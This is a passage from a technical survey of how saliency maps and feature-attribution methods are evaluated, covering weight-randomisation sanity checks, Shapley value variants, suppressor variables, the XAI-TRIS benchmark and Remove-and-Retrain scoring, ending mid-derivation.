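Integrated gradients contain the same factor x_i when the baseline is a black image. A black pixel has x_i = 0, so its attribution is 0 whatever the weights are.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight black and two white, with x = 1 for white. The trained network has gradients of 0.9 and 0.5 at the white pixels, and the randomised network has −0.4 and 0.7. These are the resulting attributions.

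| Network | First white pixel | Second white pixel | Each black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Randomised | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

The maps differ in the sign of the first pixel and in which white pixel matters more. Their rank correlation is −0.11 with signs included but 0.98 with absolute values, because the eight black pixels rank below the two white ones in both maps. Any other nonzero gradients at the white pixels would also give at least 0.98, so the absolute-value measure could hardly detect a difference between two networks on this image.

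Sundararajan and Taly (*A Note About*, 2018), replying to a paper by Adebayo and colleagues, recomputed the correlation between integrated gradients maps before and after randomisation on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to 0. When they took absolute values and excluded the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of the images, it dropped sharply and levelled off around 0.4. Multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors gives two products with about the same correlation (0.42), so the remaining similarity comes from the brightness of the pixels.

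Sundararajan and Taly conclude that the test did not show integrated gradients to be insensitive to the weights, though they don't claim that the method is trustworthy. I think they are right about the attribution values, but people usually look at pictures, and a picture that drops the values' signs does look much the same for a trained and a random network.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021), removing the input factor roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps of an image classifier. On text, the factor made little difference. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the explanation sums the attributions over that list, so positive and negative values largely cancel. For a sentiment classifier based on BERT, the typical similarity after randomisation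 was close to zero with or without the factor. Integrated gradients' failure on images therefore doesn't extend to every kind of input.

### Edge detectors and localisation scores

An edge detector is a classical image filter that marks places where brightness changes sharply. It needs no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found that some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop, looked strikingly similar to it.

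They also showed how a convolutional network can produce edges without having learned anything. Their example slides one 3 × 3 filter w across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ a_{i+k, j+l} · w_{kl}, with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 at positions where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area all nine values of a are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge some units are active and others are not, the sum changes, and the edge shows up in the map.

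This is a problem for scores that compare a map with an object's box or outline. If the object has more detail than its background, an edge map puts much of its weight inside the box and gets credit for finding what the network uses. The centre rule in the pointing game gets credit in a similar way, but an edge map is easier to mistake for a good explanation than a dot in the middle, because it traces the object's contours. Benchmark designers can measure the effect by adding an edge filter as a model-blind baseline, as in the XAI-TRIS benchmark (see the next section).

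*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, found that the two kinds of evidence conflicted. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, pointed at the diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM did, but it did worse in the weight test. The table gives the rank correlation with the original map, averaged over 40 images.

| Randomised part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
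|---|---|---|
| Classifier (top layer) | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| and the next four blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| and the next four blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* attributes much of the SmoothGrad map to low-level image structure and advises caution with its localisation scores. The caution is reasonable, but the numbers only partly support the explanation. A map of pure image structure would stay the same when the whole network was randomised, and this one mostly did not. SmoothGrad seems to depend on features the network learned below its top layers. Whether this is a fault depends on how much a correct map should change when only the top of the network is random.

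### How much should a correct map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a correct map should often change only a little. They write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, f can't respond to it, whatever g is. A faithful explainer must therefore score that pixel near zero both before and after randomisation. In one of their examples, a lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant after they randomised all of VGG-16 above its twelfth layer.

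Strong activations also tend to survive randomisation. If two equally large groups of units in φ differ in activation by a factor of ten and random weights combine them, the weaker group has about a 3% chance or less of contributing more than the stronger one, according to a theorem by Binder and colleagues. The regions that produced strong activations therefore tend to dominate the randomised network's output too. In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, randomising that layer may change little. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for its 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a saliency map that changed completely would have been wrong.

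Their other objection concerns the measure. One factor in the SSIM of two patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is 0, so the similarity is close to 0, which is the best possible result in this test. An explainer could use the network's weights as the seed of a random number generator and return the numbers as a map. It would do better than nearly every real method. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the gradient's good result may come from its noisiness.

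Binder and colleagues also compared the ranking with an occlusion test, in which they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backprop and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, although Guided Backprop does poorly in the weight test. A plain edge detector might do well too, because blurring removes edges and a network probably needs the edges of the object, so the result is limited support for Guided Backprop. Binder and colleagues call occlusion an imperfect criterion because it produces implausible images.

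They accept the basic idea that changing the weights should affect the explanation. But they advise using the test only to check for an effect, not to rank the explainers that show one. This seems right to me, given how strongly the ranking favours noise.

### The same explainer on other tasks and networks

Two correct maps can also look alike because the image contains only one thing to highlight. An MNIST image is just a digit on a black background, so a trained network uses the digit and a random network responds to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

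They designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore something that an untrained one responds to. In one task, MNIST images could also contain a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the shape and another the digit, each with 99% accuracy. For the same image, the gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. These maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

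Another task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only objects from one group of classes determined the label. After training on these pairs, the network was about 77% accurate. Both explainers highlighted mainly the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one not trained on the pairs.

The evidence is mostly example pictures, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the weights. On an ordinary photograph of one object, the method's maps for a trained and a random network may still be almost the same, so the evidence doesn't make it useful there. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between explainers, since both methods pass when the task is suitable.

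Their argument seems to apply to the label test too. A network that memorises shuffled labels for handwritten digits still has to tell the images apart by their strokes, so a correct map of that network would also highlight strokes.

The network affects the result as much as the task does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backprop, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They inspected maps for 15 detections and scored how much the maps changed after randomisation. All four explainers got the same high score on EfficientDet-D0 and the same, somewhat lower score on SSD. They differed only on Faster R-CNN, where both versions of Guided Backprop scored far lower than the other two explainers.

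EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units at which Guided Backprop could cut off gradients, so the method behaves like the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM even when the pattern had shifted. The sample of fifteen detections is small and the scoring was subjective, but a pass or fail clearly applies only to an explainer on a particular network.

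### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. The first, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before the comparison and randomises the network from the bottom up. Averaging removes much of the noise that made gradients score well on the test. The SSIM of gradient-based methods rose strongly, while that of Guided Backprop hardly changed. The largest gap between explainers shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains at most part of the original differences.

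The second, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map, ê is the map of the random network, and ξ is the entropy of the map's histogram. The entropy is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread evenly over the range. The test assumes that a random network should have a more disordered explanation.

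Under this measure, Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. The maps from all ten explainers changed to some degree, so all ten passed if the test is treated as pass or fail. No explainer was consistently best across networks. A random map, which Hedström and colleagues included as a lower bound, didn't always rank last.

They also measured the tests' reliability, which is how stable the results are under small disturbances and how clearly they change under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of explainers, the original test was never the best, but its scores of 0.52 to 0.69 were not far below Efficient MPRT's 0.55 to 0.74. The new measure also ignores where values appear in a map. It is computed from the map's histogram, which doesn't change when the pixels are shuffled, so an explainer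 could put every value in the wrong place and get the same score.

Researchers still use the older version, with adjustments, and the result can depend on the choice of similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image classifier that produces its own explanation map. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but their top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give, and their rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. If all values in two maps lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their cosine similarity is at least 0.98 however the values are arranged.

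*Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises the network step by step, tabulates how similar the maps are once every layer is random, and leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. Scores from a fully random network avoid the problem of trained lower layers, but they still favour noisy maps, because noise also gives a rank correlation near zero.

The result also depends on which layer is randomised. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), randomising single layers gave correlations of 0.10 or 0.11 for three of the four layers listed and 0.92 for the other. A researcher who tested only the layer that gave 0.92 would have rejected the explainer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic because of the test's known shortcomings.

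### Sensitive to the weights, but faithful?

An explanation that passes depends on the weights or on what the network learned from the labels, but it may still be incorrect. In the four-feature example, an explainer could return {x₂} for the model f(x) = x₁ and {x₁} for f(x) = x₂. Its output would change with the model but be wrong both times. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Given the objections above, they are necessary only if the two networks differ in what they use on the images tested.

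Researchers can also design an explainer to pass the sanity checks. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, start from gradient-times-input and compute a map for every possible label. The map for the predicted label keeps a pixel only if its score for that label is positive and the highest of all labels, or negative and the lowest. They set every other pixel to 0. In a random network with many labels, few pixels meet either condition, so the map is almost blank and the image is no longer visible in it.

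Gupta and Arora argue on theoretical grounds that a trained network's map keeps much of its content because the predicted label has a much larger output than the others. The competition may well remove irrelevant pixels, but the blank map of a random network is not evidence that it does. That map would be just as blank if the competition removed the wrong pixels from the trained network's map.

The same limit applies to good results on new kinds of models. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a graph network for weather forecasting, similar to Google DeepMind's GraphCast, and compared the trained network with five random ones. Integrated gradients did fairly well on this test, both for a forecast of Hurricane Laura and for 50 random targets, unlike in the early image experiments. The maps therefore reflect something the network learned about the weather. Testing whether the forecast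 depends on the highlighted regions would require changing the input weather data there and running the network again.

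## Correlated features: importance in the model and importance in the data

A researcher can test how a model uses a feature by changing that feature and leaving the others alone. When features are correlated, this can produce inputs that never occur in real data. Changing the correlated features together keeps the inputs realistic but mixes up the features' effects. Shapley values, which the explainer SHAP estimates, come in two versions, one for each approach.

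### Two versions of the Shapley value

For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ).

The sum runs over every set S of other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The value function v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in S are known. A model can't run with features missing, so v has to average the model's output over values of the missing features.

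The conditional version, also called observational, averages over the values that occur together with the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The interventional version, also called marginal, holds the known features fixed and draws the missing ones from the whole dataset, whether or not the combination is realistic:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

In general, importance in the model and importance in the data agree only if the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

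Take the model f(x) = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.9. The input to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 should expect x₁ to be 0.9, so the two value functions differ only in the row where x₂ alone is known.

| Known features | v, conditional | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.9 | 0 |
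| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two orders, each with weight ½. The conditional values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55 and φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45.

The interventional values are 1 and 0. The conditional version therefore gives almost half the credit to a feature that the model ignores.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for linear models that shows where this credit comes from. If x₁ has weight β₁, x₂ has weight 0 and their correlation is ρ, the conditional value of x₂ is ρβ₁x₂/2. This value grows with the correlation and has the same sign as x₂. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model still outputs 1, but the conditional values of x₁ and x₂ become 1.45 and −0.45.

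In the four-feature example from the first section, x₁ and x₂ both equal the label. If the two labels are equally common, the conditional version gives x₁ and x₂ 0.25 each on a row with label 1, whether the model is f(x) = x₁ or f(x) = x₂. It depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data, so here its answer matches the data-based reference, {x₁, x₂}. The interventional version gives 0.5 to the feature the model uses and 0 to the other, but it requires running the model on rows that the dataset doesn't contain.

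### Which version is correct?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to argue for the interventional version. They distinguish a property of the world, such as a person's age, from the number that enters the model. A person's properties may cause one another in unknown ways, but only the numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one number while leaving the rest alone. A feature's contribution is therefore the effect of such a change, so the missing features should keep their ordinary distribution. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity and that efforts to "improve" it are a mistake.

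In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue that v(S) should be the best guess at the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S. If the best guess is the one with the smallest expected squared error, it is the conditional expectation. They warn that explanations which assume independent features "might be very wrong". They tested this on a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features, which they sorted into twelve groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional estimate was the one that lowered it most under the usual SHAP approximation.

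Each paper also reports experiments in which its preferred version is more accurate. Aas and colleagues measured error as the distance from exact conditional Shapley values. In a simulation with ten features from a skewed distribution, the usual approximation had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best estimate. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took α_j(x_j − E[X_j]) as the reference, which is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. This is exactly the interventional Shapley value for such models. Each experiment therefore tests how well a method estimates a quantity the researchers had already chosen, and neither shows which quantity to choose.

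In the linear case, the weights describe the model better than the exact conditional values do, because the weights come from the model itself. In another simulation by Aas and colleagues, the tenth feature had no effect on the label, so a well-fitted linear model gives it a weight near zero. The exact conditional values still assign it importance whenever it correlates with the other features. An explainer that correctly reported the near-zero weight would therefore lose points when scored against those values.

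Rozenfeld gives another reason to prefer the interventional version. With two features, the conditional value averages the results of two causal assumptions, that x₁ drives x₂ and that x₂ drives x₁, and neither has to be true. However, the interventional version can create unrealistic inputs, such as an age under 16 with a driving licence, for which the model's output may be meaningless. Rozenfeld treats this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation. The problem is worse if someone designs a model to mislead explainers on such inputs, as in the AXE experiments.

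### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. An explanation can be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and which one is needed depends on its purpose.

Their first case is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more. This was close to certain in advance, because the model is linear in log odds and the interventional value of a feature is therefore exactly the change from setting it to its average. The experiment mainly illustrates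 that an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature that the model ignores.

In the second case, a biologist looks for the genes behind a patient's response to a drug. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. The Lasso may have picked the wrong gene from a group, and conditional values spread the credit to the genes the Lasso dropped.

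The biologist could also get this result by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a similar linear model that shares weight among correlated features. With interventional values, the Elastic Net did about as well as the Lasso did with conditional values, and fitting it took seconds instead of six hours on a laptop. In this case, an explanation that was true to the model also helped answer the question about the data, once the model reflected the correlations.

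Conditional values can even credit a feature that was never an input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest this could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers left out, though they note that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find inputs that stand in for the attribute.

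### A feature that only cancels noise

In the examples so far, x₂ carries information that the model ignores. The reverse also happens, and a model may need a feature that says nothing about the label by itself. Suppose the label is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = label + noise, x₂ = the same noise.

The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals the label. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right label 84% of the time. Guessing from x₂ alone is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

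Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a marker for it differs between them. A model that also receives the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose the disease more accurately.

A data-based reference includes only the features that are statistically associated with the label, here {x₁}. But the model also uses x₂. Raising x₂ by 1 with x₁ fixed lowers the output by 1, an effect as large as that of x₁. An explainer that correctly returns {x₁, x₂} therefore has a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, while one that returns only {x₁} scores 1 on both. Considering only the most important feature does not solve the problem. If x₁ contains twice the noise in x₂, the best model is x₁ − 2x₂, which gives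 the suppressor, x₂, the larger weight.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the outputs of many explainers for a slightly more general version of this problem. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the model's outputs around one input) and both versions of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor. The table gives the Shapley values for f = x₁ − x₂ at two inputs with label 1.

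| Input | Interventional, x₁ | Interventional, x₂ | Conditional, x₁ | Conditional, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 | 3 | −2 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

In the first row, x₁ is at its average and gives no information about the label. The interventional version therefore gives all the credit to x₂, the feature with no association with the label. The conditional version splits the credit, because once x₁ is known, knowing x₂ determines the label. In the second row, x₁ = 3 already makes label 1 almost certain, so x₂ adds almost no information. The conditional version also fails a reference that allows credit only for x₁, even though people describe it as true to the data.

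A few methods, including Pattern, do give the suppressor exactly zero. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, Cov(x_j, f(x)). For f = x₁ − x₂, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But for the earlier model f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.9, Pattern gives 1 and 0.9, so it credits a feature that the model doesn't use. And if a model always outputs the correct label, Cov(x_j, f(x)) is the covariance of the feature with the label. Every perfect model therefore gets the same Pattern explanation, which can be computed without a model.

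### The case for scoring against the data

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for the data-based reference in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They start from how people use explanations. A radiologist might trust a diagnosis if the important pixels are in tissue that looks cancerous, and reject the model if they are elsewhere. Geneticists hope to find unknown causes of a disease, and doctors in intensive care want to know which treatments to change. All of these people take "important" to mean that a feature is related to the outcome in the world. Haufe and colleagues therefore ask for the statistical association property, under which an explainer may call a feature important only if the feature and the label are statistically dependent.

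A faithful attribution can mislead these users. The clinician who learns that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. The radiologist may reject an excellent model because it uses a patch of healthy tissue to correct for brightness. Following a recommendation to change a suppressor would change the model's output but not the patient's condition.

Haufe and colleagues also object to the usual tests of faithfulness, which remove a feature and measure how much worse the model performs, sometimes after retraining it. Removing x₂ from x₁ − x₂ makes the predictions worse, so explainers score higher on these tests if they highlight x₂. This is a weak criticism of the tests, because the model does depend on x₂, but it is a correct warning about what users can conclude from a good faithfulness score.

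There is good evidence that people read explanations of a model as explanations of the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that had used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. 42% of those papers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer.

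Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether such conclusions are safe. They simulated data in which the label is a linear function of the features, so they knew each feature's true effect. They trained accurate models and compared the explanations with the true effects by sign, ranking and choice of the most important features. SHAP and LIME typically failed to match, often even in sign, and they did worse as the number of features grew. Correlated features were one cause, but the mismatch also appeared when all features were independent.

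Suppose the label rises by 2 for each unit of x, the average x is 5, and the model has learned this exactly. At x = 4, the SHAP value is 2 · (4 − 5) = −2. This correctly describes the model, since an x of 4 lowers the output compared with the average. But it would be wrong to conclude from the minus sign that x has a negative effect on the outcome. Dividing the SHAP value by the difference between x and its average recovers the true effect, −2/−1 = 2. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helps but does not remove the problem in general. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

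The case for data-based scoring is therefore right about users, but it doesn't follow that an explainer should hide suppressors. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute, possibly to remove the attribute's influence on another input, such as a test score that is systematically lower for one group. Under their property, an explainer would have to give the attribute zero importance if it has no association with job performance. A regulator who asks whether the decision changes when only the recorded group changes would get the wrong answer. Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different information, and that a developer may want only a list of the features the model uses. They hold that the property is necessary for the purposes they list, but they don't claim it is the only meaning of a correct explanation.

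Their distinction is also less sharp than it appears. If the noise rises by 1, x₁ and x₂ rise together and x₁ − x₂ stays the same. Haufe and colleagues make this point about a similar model and conclude that such cases call into question what it means for a model to use a feature. The distinction that Janzing and colleagues draw gives an answer. A claim that the model uses x₂ is about changing only the number x₂ that enters the model, which changes the output, and not about changing the noise in the world, which doesn't.

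### A benchmark built on this view

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, turned the data-based definition into an image benchmark. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains one or both of two shapes made of four blocks, a T and an L. In three of the four tasks, the image is a weighted sum,

image = α · shape + (1 − α) · background,

where α sets how clearly the shape stands out. The tasks differ in how the label depends on the shapes.

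- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it.
- In the third task, the single shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, every image has both shapes. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one is darker.

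The backgrounds are pure noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because neighbouring pixels then share most of their noise. A model can cancel this shared noise by subtracting a pixel just outside the shape from one inside it, as x₁ − x₂ does.

The reference answer is the set of pixels that belong to the shapes. For the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes both shape positions in every image, because a missing shape is as informative as a present one. Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They left the logistic regression out of the three tasks that a linear model can't solve. They applied sixteen explainers and scored only images that every suitable model had classified correctly. One score is the share of total importance that falls inside the reference. Another, the earth mover's distance,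 measures how far importance would have to move across the image to match the reference.

Clark and colleagues also scored four model-blind baselines: two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), random numbers and the image itself. Results varied so much between tasks and networks that they could not name a best method, so the baselines have no fixed rank among the sixteen explainers. The baselines generally scored about the same as one another, and in some settings matched or beat several explainers. Most strikingly, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of the explainers on smoothed backgrounds in the task with moving shapes and in the XOR task.

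Clark and colleagues advise some caution about the moving shapes. The networks needed a strong signal to learn that task (α = 0.375 on smoothed backgrounds, compared with 0.02 in the linear task), so the shapes were easy to see. A sharp shape on a smooth background is also ideal for an edge detector. Still, as in the pointing game, if a method can score well without access to the network, a good score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

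Most explainers scored worse on smoothed noise than on pure noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors and describe it as false attribution to the background. The models' accuracy suggests that the attribution may be correct. In the linear task, the logistic regression reached 89.7% accuracy on pure noise with α = 0.03, and 100% on smoothed noise with a weaker signal, α = 0.02. The simplest explanation is that it learned to use neighbouring background pixels to cancel the noise. If so, an explainer that highlights those pixels correctly shows what the model uses. Clark and colleagues could have checked whether the regression used those pixels by looking at its weights.

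They do recognise the related problem that a model may use only part of a shape. They say that an explanation marking only that part should count as equally correct, and the share of importance inside the reference doesn't penalise it. That share does fall, however, when an explanation assigns importance to background pixels that the model uses.

The XOR task also shows a problem with the definition. In each class, a pixel of the T is brighter in half of the images and darker in the other half. On its own, the pixel is as unrelated to the label as a suppressor, and it becomes informative only together with the L. Under the statistical association property, applied to single features, it should get no credit. Clark and colleagues count it as important because their design links it to the label. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing how they made the data, and a statistical test of each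 pixel would not support it.

### The question each reference answers

The two kinds of reference correspond to different questions, and the two small examples show how the answers differ. In the first example, the label is x₁ plus a little noise.

| Question | f = x₁, with x₂ correlated | f = x₁ − x₂, with x₂ pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs change this model's output when they change alone? (mechanism) | {x₁} | {x₁, x₂} |
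| Which features are associated with the label? (data) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} |

The data-based reference describes the model too broadly in the first case and too narrowly in the second. A researcher therefore can't correct a data-based score by assuming that it always errs in the same direction.

A statistical test of each feature against the label often answers the question about the data without an explainer, and Wilming and colleagues mention such tests as a way to estimate their own reference. A model and an explainer could add something when single features reveal little, as with a disease that depends on a combination of genes. But in such cases, as in the XOR task, single-feature association is also the wrong reference.

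Many of the users that Haufe and colleagues describe need to know a feature's importance in both the model and the data. One of their examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, although blood pressure varies with age. A faithful explanation would show that a model's output changes with the recorded age, and the data would show that age and the disease are unrelated. A user would need both facts to infer that the model probably uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

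## Scores that remove features and train a new model

A benchmark can also score an explanation without a reference answer, by removing the features the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much worse the predictions get. One popular version trains a new model after the removal. The score then depends mainly on what the new model can learn from the remaining data, and only indirectly on what the explained model had learned.

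### Remove and Retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this version for image classifiers and called it Remove and Retrain (ROAR). ROAR has four steps.

1. Train a network and use the explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour.
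3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The researchers repeat this for shares from 10% to 90%, training five new networks each time. The further accuracy falls, the better the explainer's score.

Retraining is needed because a mostly grey photograph is unlike anything in the original training data, so the original network may fail on it even if the remaining pixels carry enough information. When Hooker and colleagues greyed out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar inputs.

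The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, all popular explainers, did worse than a random ranking on three datasets and no better than a Sobel edge filter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions over noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions over those copies.

The drawback of retraining is that the network tested is not the one explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the removed inputs were useless or other inputs carry the same information.

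### Two copies of the label

This argument fails in the four-feature example. The model is f(x) = x₁. It ignores x₂, which is a second copy of the label. A faithful explainer ranks x₁ first and the other three features equally, so the tie must be broken at random. The table gives the average accuracy of a new model after each removal.

| Features removed | x₁ and x₂ first, whatever the model | x₁ first, the rest at random | Random order |
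|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 75% |

The faithful explainer's first two removals include x₂ one time in three, so the new model's average accuracy is ⅓ · 50% + ⅔ · 100% ≈ 83%. The explainer scores better than a random order but worse than a rule with no access to the model. Removing x₂ lowers the new model's accuracy, although the original model never used x₂.

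For models that select features, Hooker and colleagues advise masking the features the model ignores before retraining. This would fix the example, because removing x₁ would then leave 50%. But it requires knowing which features the model ignores, which is what the explainer is supposed to identify.

Their own check of ROAR has a similar problem. They generated data with 16 features,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

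where the label is 1 if z is positive, η is noise shared by all features, and ε is separate noise for each. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so they treat those four features as the correct answer. As the worst possible explanation, they ranked the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these twelve. With retraining, it held until they reached the informative four, which they take as proof that ROAR recognises a bad ranking.

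However, the twelve features are suppressors, like x₂ in x₁ − x₂. The least-squares model in this test has weights proportional to a − c·d, where c = (a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01). A feature whose entry in a is zero therefore still gets a weight, which the model uses to cancel the noise η. The quick fall without retraining probably did show that the original model depended on these features. The retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so ROAR agrees with the data-based reference here and not with the original model.

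### When the mask gives away the class

A new model can also learn from the shape of the removed regions. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a task where the class is the side of the image where an object appears. A good explainer marks the object, and removing it leaves a grey patch on that side. The new model can predict the class from the patch's position, so accuracy stays high and the explainer gets a bad score.

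The four-feature example can show the same effect. Suppose an explainer ranks x₁ and x₂ first, then x₃ if the label is 1 and x₄ if it is 0. After three removals, the only feature left is a coin flip, but the new model can reach 100% accuracy by checking whether x₃ or x₄ is missing.

Rong and colleagues describe the effect with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For the altered image x′, the class C and the mask M of removed pixels,

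I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

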